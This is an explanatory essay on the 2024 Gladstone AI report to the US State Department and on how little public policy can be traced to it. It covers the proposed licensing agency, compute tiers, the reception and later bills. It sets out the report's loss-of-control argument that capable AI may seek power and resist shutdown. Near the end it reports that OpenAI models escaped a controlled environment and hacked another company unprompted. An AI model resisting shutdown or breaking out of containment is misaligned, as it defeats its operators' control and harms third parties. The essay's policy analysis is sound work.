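# The 2024 Gladstone AI report to the US State Department and why little policy can be traced to it

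## How the report was commissioned, what it said and how it was received

The Gladstone report is a plan for US government action against catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Gladstone AI, a four-person company, wrote it under contract to the US State Department, which was not obliged to adopt it. The company delivered the report on 26 February 2024 and released it to the public two weeks later. The report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), proposed a federal agency with power to license AI development, criminal as well as civil liability for harm, tighter controls on the AI supply chain, and an international body to check that countries comply. The press covered it widely. It is much harder to establish what governments did with it, because officials can use or ignore a document without leaving a public record.

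### The commission

Edouard and Jeremie Harris are brothers who were running an AI start-up together when OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. As they recounted in VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, GPT-3 convinced them that models improve as developers scale them up, and that the industry had already made considerable progress in doing so. They left their company and spent the next year on technical research and on briefing defence and security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain. With Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, they founded Gladstone AI in 2021 or 2022, depending on the account.

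Many of the US officials at the brothers' earliest briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said that some other team was responsible, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. In late 2021 the brothers reached the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, where some teams have a mandate to work across agencies on dangers from emerging technologies, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. Beall and Jeremie Harris briefed the bureau, and in October 2022 it put out a tender for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone AI won the tender, and public records show a $250,000 contract from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

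Most of this story comes from the Harrises; the records confirm only the contract. By their account, the winning bidder had already briefed the office that wrote the tender. Jeremie Harris told the interviewer in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that the team there already saw why larger and more powerful models mattered, so client and author shared a premise before the research began. The brothers also say they changed their minds about regulation. In a press release from Gladstone AI (2024), Edouard Harris recalled being somewhat sceptical at first about regulating the leading AI companies, and credited people inside those companies with changing that view. The same release describes a for-profit firm that gets most of its revenue from government and takes no money from venture capital or donors. This keeps the firm at a distance from the AI industry, but it still has a commercial interest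 in its own recommendations. It sells AI briefings to officials, and the plan recommends, as TIME pointed out, that the government invest heavily in educating officials about AI.

The work took thirteen months by the authors' count. They spoke with more than two hundred people, including officials of the US, British and Canadian governments, cloud providers, AI safety organisations, security specialists, and contacts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that they had also sought out sceptics of AI risk, and that experts on weapons of mass destruction from across the US government had tested the draft recommendations for weak points in a series of workshops. The plan's bibliography also lists a "Deliverable 2" of 2023, a survey of AI technologies and research by the same three authors. Some officials therefore knew Gladstone's thinking long before February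 2024, which makes the plan's influence harder to date.

### Models, weights and compute

Most of the plan concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In early 2024 these included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Training such a model produces a very large set of learned numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and train it further, which is an easy and cheap way to remove the developer's safeguards. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, and the developer cannot recall them once they are released.

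Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, a section-by-section reading of the plan, cites an estimate of 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes how the United States and the European Union have both used thresholds to trigger duties such as reporting, testing and incident monitoring. Compute on this scale takes large numbers of specialised chips, which governments can track and withhold more easily than software. This is why the plan includes export controls, which are rules that require government permission to send listed goods, software or technology abroad.

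### Two risks and a race

The report covers only two kinds of catastrophe. One is weaponization, in which people use AI to shut down a power grid, design a biological weapon, flood a country with disinformation, direct swarms of drones or carry out other attacks. VentureBeat noted that no AI system in early 2024 could carry out such an attack in full, although there were early signs of progress. Harris and colleagues also worried that a foreign state could steal a model's weights from an American company and use them against the United States.

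Loss of control is the possibility that an AI system escapes human efforts to direct or stop it. The report links this risk to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that outperforms people in every economically or strategically relevant field. It argues that developers cannot yet make sure that training gives a system the goals they intended. A highly competent system will find effective ways to reach whatever goals it has. For most goals, these include gaining power over its surroundings and preventing a shutdown, since a system that is off achieves nothing. On this argument, a capable system with the wrong goals could work against its operators even though nobody designed it to.

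Ian Krietzberg, who reviewed the full text for TheStreet, wrote in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) that the report conceded it had no direct empirical evidence that a future AGI would behave dangerously, and none that it would behave safely. It relied on theoretical arguments and on experiments with weaker systems, an approach in which it acknowledged "significant limitations".

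According to the report, competition between the laboratories makes both risks worse. The first company to reach AGI could expect to take most of the economic gains, so every company has reason to move fast. None has an immediate commercial reason to spend on safety or security beyond what brings in revenue, though some may do so out of conviction. Weak security makes theft of the weights, and therefore weaponization, more likely, while too little safety research leaves developers less able to control what they build. If this is right, the companies cannot easily fix the problem on their own, because any company that slows down loses ground to the others. This is the report's case for government intervention, and the rest of its plan depends on it.

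The authors meant the interviews to show that the race was already doing damage. TIME's companion story, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, relays several of the accounts. One employee described a lax approach to safety at a laboratory that did not want to slow down. Another feared that their laboratory could not contain an AGI that it expected to build soon. Many technical staff privately judged their employers' security too weak to stop a sophisticated and sustained attempt at theft. The authors named no people or companies, understandably, since the interviewees feared losing their influence if they spoke publicly. But readers cannot tell how common such views were. Mowshowitz, who largely shares the authors' view of the danger, objected that a few alarming quotations could come from the most worried of two hundred people, and asked for percentages.

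One widely repeated estimate in the plan had little support. Gladstone AI had asked experts at frontier laboratories for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and the answers ran from 4% to 20%. According to Krietzberg, Edouard Harris later wrote that only five to ten people had answered and that the 20% was something of an outlier. Gladstone AI itself called the estimates informal and probably biased. Mowshowitz added that the question was loose enough for an election result to count. The range therefore gives very little indication of the size of the risk, though it does reflect the mood of a few well-placed people.

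### The five lines of effort

The plan groups its recommendations into five lines of effort, in rough order of time.

1. Interim safeguards. Within one to three years the president and federal agencies would set up an AI Observatory to follow the field, impose "responsible AI development and adoption" (RADA) safeguards on developers, and create a task force to oversee them. They would also control the supply chain for advanced AI, including by export controls.
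2. Preparedness. Working groups across government, training for officials, a list of warning signs and a set of contingency plans would ready the government for an AI emergency.
3. Research and standards. The government would fund technical work on AI safety, including alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and would write safety and security standards.
4. Law. Congress would create a licensing agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA), along with civil and criminal liability and emergency powers against fast-moving incidents. The authors put this stage four or more years out.
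5. International rules. The United States would seek a treaty, an International AI Agency to verify that countries keep to it, and a joint regime with allies to control the AI supply chain.

The interim measures come first to give officials time to learn enough to run the permanent ones, and the domestic rules come before the international ones because they are meant to serve as the model. The controls also overlap so that no single failure should be fatal, which is where the report's title comes from.

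The report compares stricter and looser rules by their "breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a model equal to the current best. Its worked example aims for 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. A longer timeline gives a government more warning but restricts developers more. The report leaves the actual values to future regulators, and Edouard Harris later had to remind readers that every numerical threshold in the plan was an example.

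The report also said that some of its recommendations might be flawed and that specialists should vet them. It added that existing offices could take over some of the jobs it had assigned to new ones, which makes its influence harder to trace. If an existing agency does something like the AI Observatory's work under another name, it might be following the plan or might never have heard of it.

### The launch in March 2024

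TIME obtained the plan early and published an exclusive on Monday 11 March 2024, the day of release. CNN followed that week. Both headlines used the phrase "extinction-level", which comes from the full text and describes the worst case. The summary that most readers could get mentions human extinction only in a footnote defining catastrophic risk. Outlets with different politics covered the story, including Fox Business, in *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans*, and the progressive site Common Dreams. The government trade publication Nextgov was still covering it in April, in *Former DHS AI official comments on new extinction-level event study* (2024).

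Few of these readers had the full report. The thirteen-page executive summary was public, but anyone who wanted the full text had to request it, as Mowshowitz did. Sources differ on its length. TIME reported 247 pages for the version the State Department received, Gladstone AI gave 280 in its own release, and Mowshowitz counted 284, or 161 without the references and acknowledgements.

Coverage often made the plan sound more official than it was. Its first page carries a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own and do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government. The department did not answer TIME's requests for comment. In *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, Egan reports that a State Department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the work, but stressed that it did not represent the government's views.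 White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson responded by calling President Biden's existing executive order on AI the most significant step any government had taken on the technology and urging Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. In the remarks Egan quotes, Patterson took up none of Gladstone's recommendations.

Opinion outside government was mixed. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that there was "a lot of hype" around AI and doubted that AGI was near, but he thought the five lines of effort offered good ways forward and especially praised the supply-chain proposals. Others complained that the plan focused on a technology that did not yet exist and neglected current harms such as biased algorithms. The plan also had enthusiastic supporters. In *AI Safety Action Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong on the day of release, one reader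 who had skimmed the full text called it detailed, concrete and surprisingly polished for so few authors.

Mowshowitz's verdict is more useful for judging what the plan could do, because he was on the authors' side. He thought a document with the government's name attached might give readers new to the subject "social permission" to take the risk seriously, but would do little to change an informed sceptic's mind. He also thought the authors had failed to answer the best argument against them, which was that governments regulate badly and Congress seldom passes a law as its designers drew it up. Responding to TIME's summary of the proposal to outlaw training above a compute threshold, Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called its adoption "extremely unlikely" without some outside shock.

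### What would count as a trace

A prediction like Allen's is easy to check by seeing whether the law exists. It is harder to tell whether Gladstone AI influenced a law or an order, since governments can reach the same idea in many ways. Three questions help to determine this for every recommendation in the plan.

The finished plan cannot have caused any measure officials adopted before 26 February 2024, although the earlier briefings and workshops might have helped bring it about.

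If no government later took the proposed step, only the inaction needs explaining. A partial or renamed version still counts as something that happened, and its details determine how close it is to the original proposal.

A trace of the plan is public evidence that a decision drew on it, for instance a citation, a decision-maker's own account, or distinctive wording that officials took over. Licences and compute thresholds were common ideas by early 2024, and Mowshowitz remarks that many people had converged on proposals of this form over the previous year. A law with a compute threshold is therefore poor evidence of Gladstone's influence, but an official memo about "RADA safeguards" would be strong evidence, because that label is so particular to the plan.

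Failing to find a trace of the report in policy proves less than finding one would, because the State Department ordered the plan to inform its own decision, and offices that deal with weapons proliferation publish little of their reasoning. Where no trace turns up, the safe conclusion is that nobody has publicly shown that the report had any influence.

A text can also influence officials in three ways. In direct use, it settles a decision, as Gladstone's assessment would have if it had led the bureau to add AI to its list. In conceptual use, it changes how officials think, perhaps years before they decide anything. In symbolic use, officials cite it to support a decision they have already made. In the White House's reply in March 2024, Patterson defended an existing policy by citing the president's own order rather than the report, so the reply was not even symbolic use.

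## The bureau's own decision, and the authors' briefings and lobbying

The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation ordered the Gladstone report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. If the report was ever put to direct use, it was most likely in this decision. The bureau had chosen the question itself, had already heard the authors' briefings, and could presumably add AI to those risks without a vote in Congress.

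No public record shows what the bureau decided, or whether it decided at all. TIME asked the department about the outcome in March 2024 and got no reply. The department's public work on AI gives some indirect evidence, most of which suggests that the bureau did not follow Gladstone's recommendations.

### AI at the State Department

The bureau was already interested in AI before the Harris brothers reached it in late 2021. In October 2020 Christopher Ford, who then headed the bureau, said the State Department needed full-time specialists in the security problems arising from fast-moving fields such as AI and machine learning, the Arms Control Association reported. He was explaining why the department planned to create a separate bureau for cyberspace and emerging technologies.

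Other offices in the department were also responsible for AI. Before the report arrived, the department had set up a special envoy's office for critical and emerging technology, which covered AI, according to an announcement on U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's website. Under President Biden, a neighbouring bureau for arms control, deterrence and stability also handled AI, according to a profile of the bureau by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology.

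In November 2023, three months before Gladstone AI delivered its plan, the department released a 68-page report on AI and weapons proliferation by its own International Security Advisory Board. The board warned that AI would probably make biological and chemical weapons easier to develop, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023). ExecutiveGov noted that Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary for arms control and international security, had requested the report. Jenkins also oversaw the bureau that hired Gladstone AI. Any later step by the department against AI-assisted weapons could therefore have resulted from the board's report as much as from Gladstone's.

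The bureau did not survive in its old form. In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio published a plan to reorganise the department. It proposed merging the bureau with its arms control neighbour and creating a new Bureau of Emerging Threats that would report to the same under secretary. The legal and policy site Just Security, which summarised the plan, asked whether the changes would preserve the department's expertise and institutional memory. This matters here because anything officials had learned from working with Gladstone AI was with the staff and in the files of one of the merged offices.

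The department formally launched the Bureau of Emerging Threats in March 2026. The bureau has five offices, covering cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment, according to ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*. A department spokesperson listed the misuse of AI among the threats the bureau would address. The department did not disclose the bureau's budget or staffing levels, according to Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*.

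This is the closest thing on record to evidence that the report influenced policy. A State Department bureau now counts AI among the dangers it addresses, and it is in the arms control wing, where the commissioning bureau also was. But neither news account mentions Gladstone AI, and the new bureau looks much like the one Ford was defending in 2020. The officials also described only half of the report's subject, weaponization, when they spoke of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups turning AI against the United States. None of those quoted raised loss of control, which was the more unusual part of Gladstone's case and so would have been better evidence of the report's influence. The safest conclusion is that the department eventually took on AI as a security threat, and that nobody has publicly linked this to the report it paid for.

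### Preparing for an AI emergency

The executive branch could also carry out the plan's second line of effort, on preparedness. Harris and colleagues argued that officials' understanding of advanced AI was uneven and that governments have to plan for emergencies before they happen. They proposed an interagency working group for each of the plan's five lines of effort, education and training for officials, a framework of "indications and warnings", and scenario-based contingency plans.

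Indications and warnings are a tool of military intelligence. Analysts agree in advance on the signs that tend to come before an attack, watch for them, and issue a warning when enough appear. For AI, such a sign might be the theft of a leading model's weights, or a model's success on a test of a dangerous skill. Contingency plans set out what each agency does after a warning.

The contingency plans were a small part of the scheme, but Harris and colleagues expected regulators to set the limits on AI training according to how much warning the contingency planners needed. The plan's 18-month breakout timeline was a placeholder until the planners determined that.

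Later federal measures only loosely resemble parts of this list. The State Department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI over two years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*. That training introduces employees to tools such as the department's own chatbot, whereas Gladstone wanted officials to be ready for a dangerous incident. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in 2026, requires a federal working group, but the group's task is to speed up the cyber defence of civilian government systems, according to *After Executive Order 14409* by the security company CrowdStrike.

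The closest match to indications and warnings is a centre for sharing information about AI threats, which the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned to the Department of Homeland Security. Tevora, a security consultancy, calls it a cornerstone of the plan's cybersecurity strategy. The centre could supply information for warnings, but someone would still have to decide which signs justify one. Banks and electricity companies have run similar centres for more than two decades, so officials could easily have had the idea without Gladstone.

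Contingency planning has no public counterpart. In November 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, was still urging the government to prepare plans for AI risk scenarios and set up an interagency working group on AI and national security. It would have had little reason to recommend either if it knew they already existed. But agencies keep contingency plans secret, so this is evidence only about public policy.

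### Briefings before ChatGPT

Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, gave the best testimony that the authors influenced officials. In June 2024 he called the Gladstone team "instrumental in bringing DHS leadership up to speed on advanced AI". He said they had helped the department prepare for generative AI well before the release of ChatGPT.

Bunnell's statement is useful, but it does not concern the report. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the month of the State Department contract, so Bunnell was describing briefings given to a different department before the research had properly begun. The statement appeared in a press release from Gladstone AI, which sells training and consulting to government and could choose whom and what to quote. Bunnell did not name any decision that the briefings changed.

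Still, a former official put his name to it, and it fits Jeremie Harris's account to GZERO of briefing everyone from cabinet secretaries to working-level staff. It is reasonable to think that some people at Homeland Security understood AI better, and earlier, because of the Harrises and Beall, which would be conceptual use of the briefings. The same release describes the firm as a founding member of the Commerce Department's AI safety consortium and the first company to deliver a GPT-4-powered application to the Air Force. Those are signs of access and sales, but little evidence of influence on policy.

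### A law by the end of 2024

Mark Beall, the third author, had left Gladstone AI by the time the report came out. On the day of its release, he launched Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). The group told TIME that it wanted to make AI safety a key issue in the 2024 elections and to see AI safety legislation passed by the end of that year. It hoped to raise millions of dollars but did not disclose any commitments.

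The timetable was far more ambitious than the one in the plan Beall had just co-written, which put its permanent legal regime four or more years away. Congress did not come close to meeting the faster timetable. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* (Lumiere, 2026), a draft for discussion with congressional offices, cites the Brennan Center for Justice's tracker of AI bills. Members of the 118th Congress, which sat until January 2025, introduced more than 150 AI bills, and none became law.

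The Harrises approached Congress themselves in June 2024 with a policy guide they had condensed from the full report. They called for licences for AI developers, hardware suppliers and data centre providers, and for legal liability covering accidents, recklessness and deliberate misuse. Developers normally train a model and then test it, but under the guide's "Safety Forward" approach they would have to show with high confidence that a model would be safe and secure before they began to develop it. This standard is very demanding, because the authors themselves thought nobody yet knew how to ensure that training produces the intended goals.

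The guide gave whistleblowers more prominence than the plan's executive summary did, since the summary does not list protection for them among its actions. The Harrises wanted Congress to protect lab employees who raise safety concerns, and to hold open hearings on licensing and liability. Of these requests, whistleblower protection was probably the easiest to grant, because it needs no new agency or technical threshold. Yet seventeen months later CNAS was still asking Congress to pass a bill on it. If Congress does pass one, the guide will be only one of several possible sources, because others were making the same case.

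### From restraint to a race

By 2025 the brothers' advice had changed considerably. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) examined how the US government might back a national effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every task. They spent twelve months on it and interviewed more than a hundred specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers and data centre executives.

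Much of the new report is about physical security. In November 2024 the brothers toured a large AI data centre with former special forces operators, who looked for ways to attack it. The team concluded that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for more than six months. Harris and Harris also warned about the supply of parts, such as the small controller chips that monitor servers. A single Taiwanese company makes about 70% of these chips, and an attacker who took them over would gain privileged access to the servers. The brothers recommended that people with sabotage experience test new data centres at the design stage, and that as many critical components as possible be made in the United States.

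In 2024 the authors wanted to slow the race between laboratories, first through domestic rules and later through a treaty. A year later the brothers treated a race with China as already under way and wrote of an "imperative for speed". Their executive summary calls for disrupting similar projects in rival countries, but not for licences or a cap on training compute. They still thought that superintelligence might be impossible to control, and they wanted safeguards like the nuclear chain of command so that no one person or group could use it unchecked. Their earlier worry about stolen model weights had become the centre of the argument.

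Beall moved in a similar direction. In June 2025 he testified before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), as president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He called for "deregulation and acceleration", faster delivery of AI to soldiers and intelligence officers, and tighter protection against chip smuggling (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). When Representative LaHood asked about the growing number of state AI laws, Beall said his ideal was federal guardrails that would override them. He argued that light regulation of nuclear energy had potentially led to an accident and then to an overreaction in which the country lost much of the industry, and that sensible federal rules now could prevent the same thing from happening to AI.

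In one request, he urged Congress to set up a classified programme to test AI systems for "loss of control risk and weaponization risk", the Gladstone plan's two categories. The plan's executive summary does not propose such a programme. He also suggested a narrow dialogue with China about limits on superintelligence, if uncontrollable systems looked imminent and both sides could verify compliance. This is a much reduced version of the treaty in the plan's fifth line of effort.

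This shows that the report's vocabulary reached Congress through one of its authors, but no public evidence ties any official act to Beall's testimony. At the same hearing Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also asked the government to expand its capacity to test AI models and proposed using an existing centre at the Commerce Department. If Congress created such a programme, it would be hard to tell which witness had persuaded it. Beall has kept his access to Congress. In April 2026 he joined a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable and warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on key national security concerns, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min.

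### The authors or the text

The authors clearly had more contact with officials than the report's thin public record suggests, and that contact may also have influenced their own advice. Harris and Harris wrote that they had spoken to dozens of congressional offices to learn where the "Overton window" (the range of policies that politicians consider acceptable) lay and how far it would need to move. Their later advice fits within that range much better than the criminal penalties and compute caps they had proposed in 2024. The change may not have been a concession to politics, because they had other reasons for it, above all what they had heard about Chinese espionage. The government had not adopted their 2024 programme, and by 2025 they were giving priority to a different one.

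In the introduction to their 2025 report, they recalled publishing the concerns of laboratory whistleblowers and observed that most of the leading American laboratories had since improved their security somewhat. They did not say that the 2024 report had caused the improvement, and they named no government measure that followed from it. They credited other texts with changing the debate on a national project, including a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and a recommendation to Congress from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. A Virginia county keeps a redacted copy of the 2025 report on its website, but this does not show that anybody acted on it.

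The most concrete official act anyone has connected to the authors is the bureau's decision, made before either report, to spend $250,000 on a study of AI risk. Their briefings persuaded the bureau to do so, if their account of the commission is right. Nothing on the public record shows that the bureau did anything further because of the finished report.

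## Licences and limits on training compute

The State Department could have added AI to its list of monitored dangers on its own, but only Congress could create a permanent agency to license the industry. The plan's fourth line of effort proposes this agency, called FAISA, along with legal liability and emergency powers. It includes some of the plan's most drastic measures.

Harris and colleagues expected the president to have imposed the RADA safeguards by then as a temporary measure, which FAISA would make permanent.

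### Four tiers

FAISA would sort AI models into four tiers, mainly by training compute. In the plan's example, the second tier starts at 10²³ FLOP, the third at 10²⁴ and the fourth at 10²⁵.

A developer would first estimate the compute for a planned training run. Below 10²³ FLOP, the model would fall into the first tier, where most AI work was meant to continue much as before. In the second tier, the developer would take on some duties, including testing the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. A score of 70% would move the model into the third tier regardless of how much compute the developer had used. The plan includes this test because compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a skilled developer can get more out of fewer operations. However, developers would not have to test first-tier models, so the plan could miss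 some that would score 70%.

A developer in the third tier would have to meet safety and security requirements for training, monitoring and deploying the model, and protect the model's weights from theft. Gladstone thought that a leak of weights from this tier could irreversibly damage national security. TIME described the central requirement as government permission, both to train a new model and to deploy it. The government could therefore refuse permission before a company had spent anything on training, and again before release.

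Nobody could get a licence for the fourth tier, because the authors judged the risk of losing control of such models too high for anyone to train one yet. According to TIME, the agency could raise the compute limit once there was enough evidence that the most advanced models were safe, or lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous capabilities. The authors also hoped that the ban would calm the race between developers and give chip makers less reason to hurry.

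### Liability and emergency powers

The civil part of the liability regime would impose a duty of care on developers to prevent accidental harm, keep their systems from breaking into other people's, protect model weights and guard against unauthorised use. The plan also includes strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was not careless. A developer could avoid strict liability by volunteering for the rules of the third tier. This is one of the plan's cleverer ideas, because it depends less on the regulator choosing the right threshold. A company that believes its model is harmless could stay outside the third tier, but it would have to pay for any harm the model caused.

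Under the report's proposals, criminal liability could extend to every level of the AI supply chain, and the offences would include ignoring an order to stop. Mowshowitz accepted that the stakes justified criminal penalties but wanted the offences defined more narrowly, especially breaching "the conditions".

In an emergency, officials could suspend licences, order a company to take precautions or halt certain capabilities, and, in extreme cases, impose a general moratorium. Companies could sue afterwards for their economic losses if the government had acted without good reason. Letting the government act before it has to justify itself makes sense if an incident could unfold within days, but it also gives officials a great deal of power over companies that may have done nothing wrong.

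### How many chips make a GPT-4

In the plan's example, an actor needs 18 months to train a GPT-4 equivalent. The actual time would depend mostly on how many chips the actor has. The calculation below uses round numbers for illustration and does not come from Gladstone AI.

The number of chips needed is

N = C ÷ (s × u × t)

where C is the training compute, s is the peak speed of one chip, u is the share of that speed the chip achieves in practice, and t is the time available. For GPT-4, C is about 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP. Take a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, which was among the best AI chips on sale in early 2024. Suppose it achieves 40% of that. Eighteen months is about 4.7×10⁷ seconds, so each chip completes about 1.9×10²² operations in the period, and the actor needs about 1,100 chips.

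That is a small cluster by the industry's standards. An actor with 100,000 of the same chips could do the job in about six days. To keep the breakout timeline at 18 months, a government would have to stop anyone outside the licensing system from assembling much more than a thousand of these chips or renting the equivalent from a cloud provider. Under the worst-case assumption that the actor achieves 60% of peak speed, about 740 chips are enough.

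The number falls further as developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. The rate of improvement is uncertain, but the table assumes that the compute needed for a GPT-4 equivalent halves every year.

| Years of progress | Compute needed (FLOP) | Chips needed for 18 months | Time needed with 1,100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1×10²⁵ | 1,100 | 18 months |
| 1 | 1.1×10²⁵ | 560 | 9 months |
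| 2 | 5.3×10²⁴ | 280 | 4.5 months |
| 3 | 2.6×10²⁴ | 140 | about 2 months |

After three years, 140 chips do the work of 1,100. Faster chips would reduce the number further. A regulator who wanted to keep the 18 months would have to tighten the limits every year, and a legal limit on compute would give developers a strong reason to look for algorithms that need less of it. In a passage quoted by TIME, the plan acknowledges that it "could ultimately become impractical" to stop the spread of advanced AI by controlling concentrations of compute.

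The table also helps to explain why the plan's example thresholds are so low. If a run of 2.6×10²⁴ FLOP will be enough to train a GPT-4 equivalent in three years, a threshold set at GPT-4's own compute will soon miss models that are just as capable, so a cautious regulator would start well below that level.

### The dispute over existing models

GPT-4, which was released a year before the plan and trained with an estimated 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, already fell in the forbidden tier. Mowshowitz also placed Google's Gemini Ultra, Inflection-2 (narrowly) and presumably Anthropic's Claude 3 there. TIME described the example differently, as a ban starting just above the compute used for GPT-4 and Gemini. The thresholds in the two accounts differ by only about a factor of two, which is small when each tier is ten times the last, but the difference determines whether training GPT-4 would have been legal.

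Ben Brooks, another critic who had read the full text, drew attention to the thresholds, and Mowshowitz discussed them more fully. Mowshowitz liked the design and thought some system of tiers was the only sane way to regulate, but he considered the thresholds far too low. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, is a little under halfway through the third tier, where a leak of the weights supposedly threatens national security. He thought such a leak would hardly matter within a year. He pointed out that the fourth tier would force the government either to withdraw models that people already used or to give their owners a permanent monopoly, and he wanted neither.

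His own numbers were much higher. He would have started the second tier at 10²⁴ FLOP and the third at 10²⁵ at the very least, more likely 10²⁶. He thought the lowest realistic threshold for an outright ban was 10²⁷, and that it would probably end up at 10²⁸. He expected these limits to do little damage to American competitiveness, except for future models that might really be dangerous. The plan's lower limits, he thought, would do a lot of damage and push development abroad, mostly to Britain and other friendly countries. Low limits would also make a treaty harder to negotiate.

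The industry has since far exceeded the levels in the example. A cluster of 100,000 chips of the kind described above, running for 100 days, performs about 3.5×10²⁶ operations, or 35 times the level at which the forbidden tier begins. The largest developers have clusters at least that large. In bills from 2025 and 2026, members of Congress have used 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for regulation.

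Edouard Harris replied to Mowshowitz that all the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations", and said that this also answered most of Brooks's commentary. They were meant to show how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds from the plan's principles. He said AI was changing so fast that any specific number could be out of date within months, which was also why the authors wanted the agency to have broad freedom to set its own. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but thought that readers would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway, and that the authors should have used examples they would actually choose.

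Harris is correct about the text, and his reply answers the claim that Gladstone AI had recommended a ban on GPT-4, but it does much less to answer the underlying objection. If the thresholds follow from the principles, a regulator who accepted the principles and the 18-month goal would set similar thresholds and have to lower them as algorithms improved. To set thresholds close to Mowshowitz's, the regulator would have to accept less warning or measure the timeline against a more powerful model than GPT-4. The plan allows both, so members of Congress could not tell from the example whether they were voting for an agency that would have banned GPT-4 or one that would have left it alone.

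### Allen's forecast

Greg Allen's objection to the proposed ban applied wherever the compute threshold was set. He told TIME that US policy used such thresholds to trigger extra transparency, monitoring and regulatory requirements, never to make a training run illegal. The best-known example was the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Allen thought only an outside shock was likely to change this approach.

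Mowshowitz replied that a sceptic would probably have said the same about a reporting threshold a year or two earlier. He said the government had since adopted one after a shock, and that he expected more shocks.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had breakthrough cybersecurity abilities. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, this led to President Trump's executive order on frontier AI in June. That month the administration also restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most advanced models and asked OpenAI to hold one back. The think tank considers these steps de facto licensing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company without human direction, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

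These were surely the kind of shocks that Allen thought might overturn his forecast, but Congress has still not outlawed training above any compute threshold. Lawmakers became much more willing to let the government stop a dangerous model, though most of their bills would allow developers to train a model of any size until something looked wrong.

### Evaluation before deployment

Licensing was already a familiar idea in Washington when the plan arrived. OpenAI openly argued for licences for powerful models in 2023, before the political mood turned against regulation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In September 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published a framework for AI legislation that included an independent licensing body.

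A group led by Mitt Romney outlined the main Senate proposal of 2024 in April, a month after the Gladstone launch. In December the group introduced a bill to create a Commerce Department office that would review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later. The timing is weak evidence of Gladstone's influence, because Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed licensing to their colleagues before Gladstone's plan existed.

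Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate in September 2025. Under the bill, anyone using more than 10²⁶ operations to develop a model would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that did not take part could not deploy the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill would not stop a developer that took part from deploying a model that did badly in the tests, and its ban does not cover training. Within 360 days the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which would have to cover licensing requirements and could recommend a new agency. Officials would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation.

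The bill does not name Gladstone AI, but it resembles the plan more than the other bills discussed here do. The first incidents it lists are loss of control and weaponization by a foreign adversary, which are the plan's two categories of risk. It provides for contingency planning, monitoring AI hardware, and updating rules as algorithms become more efficient. It also provides for classified testing, which Mark Beall had urged on a House committee three months earlier.

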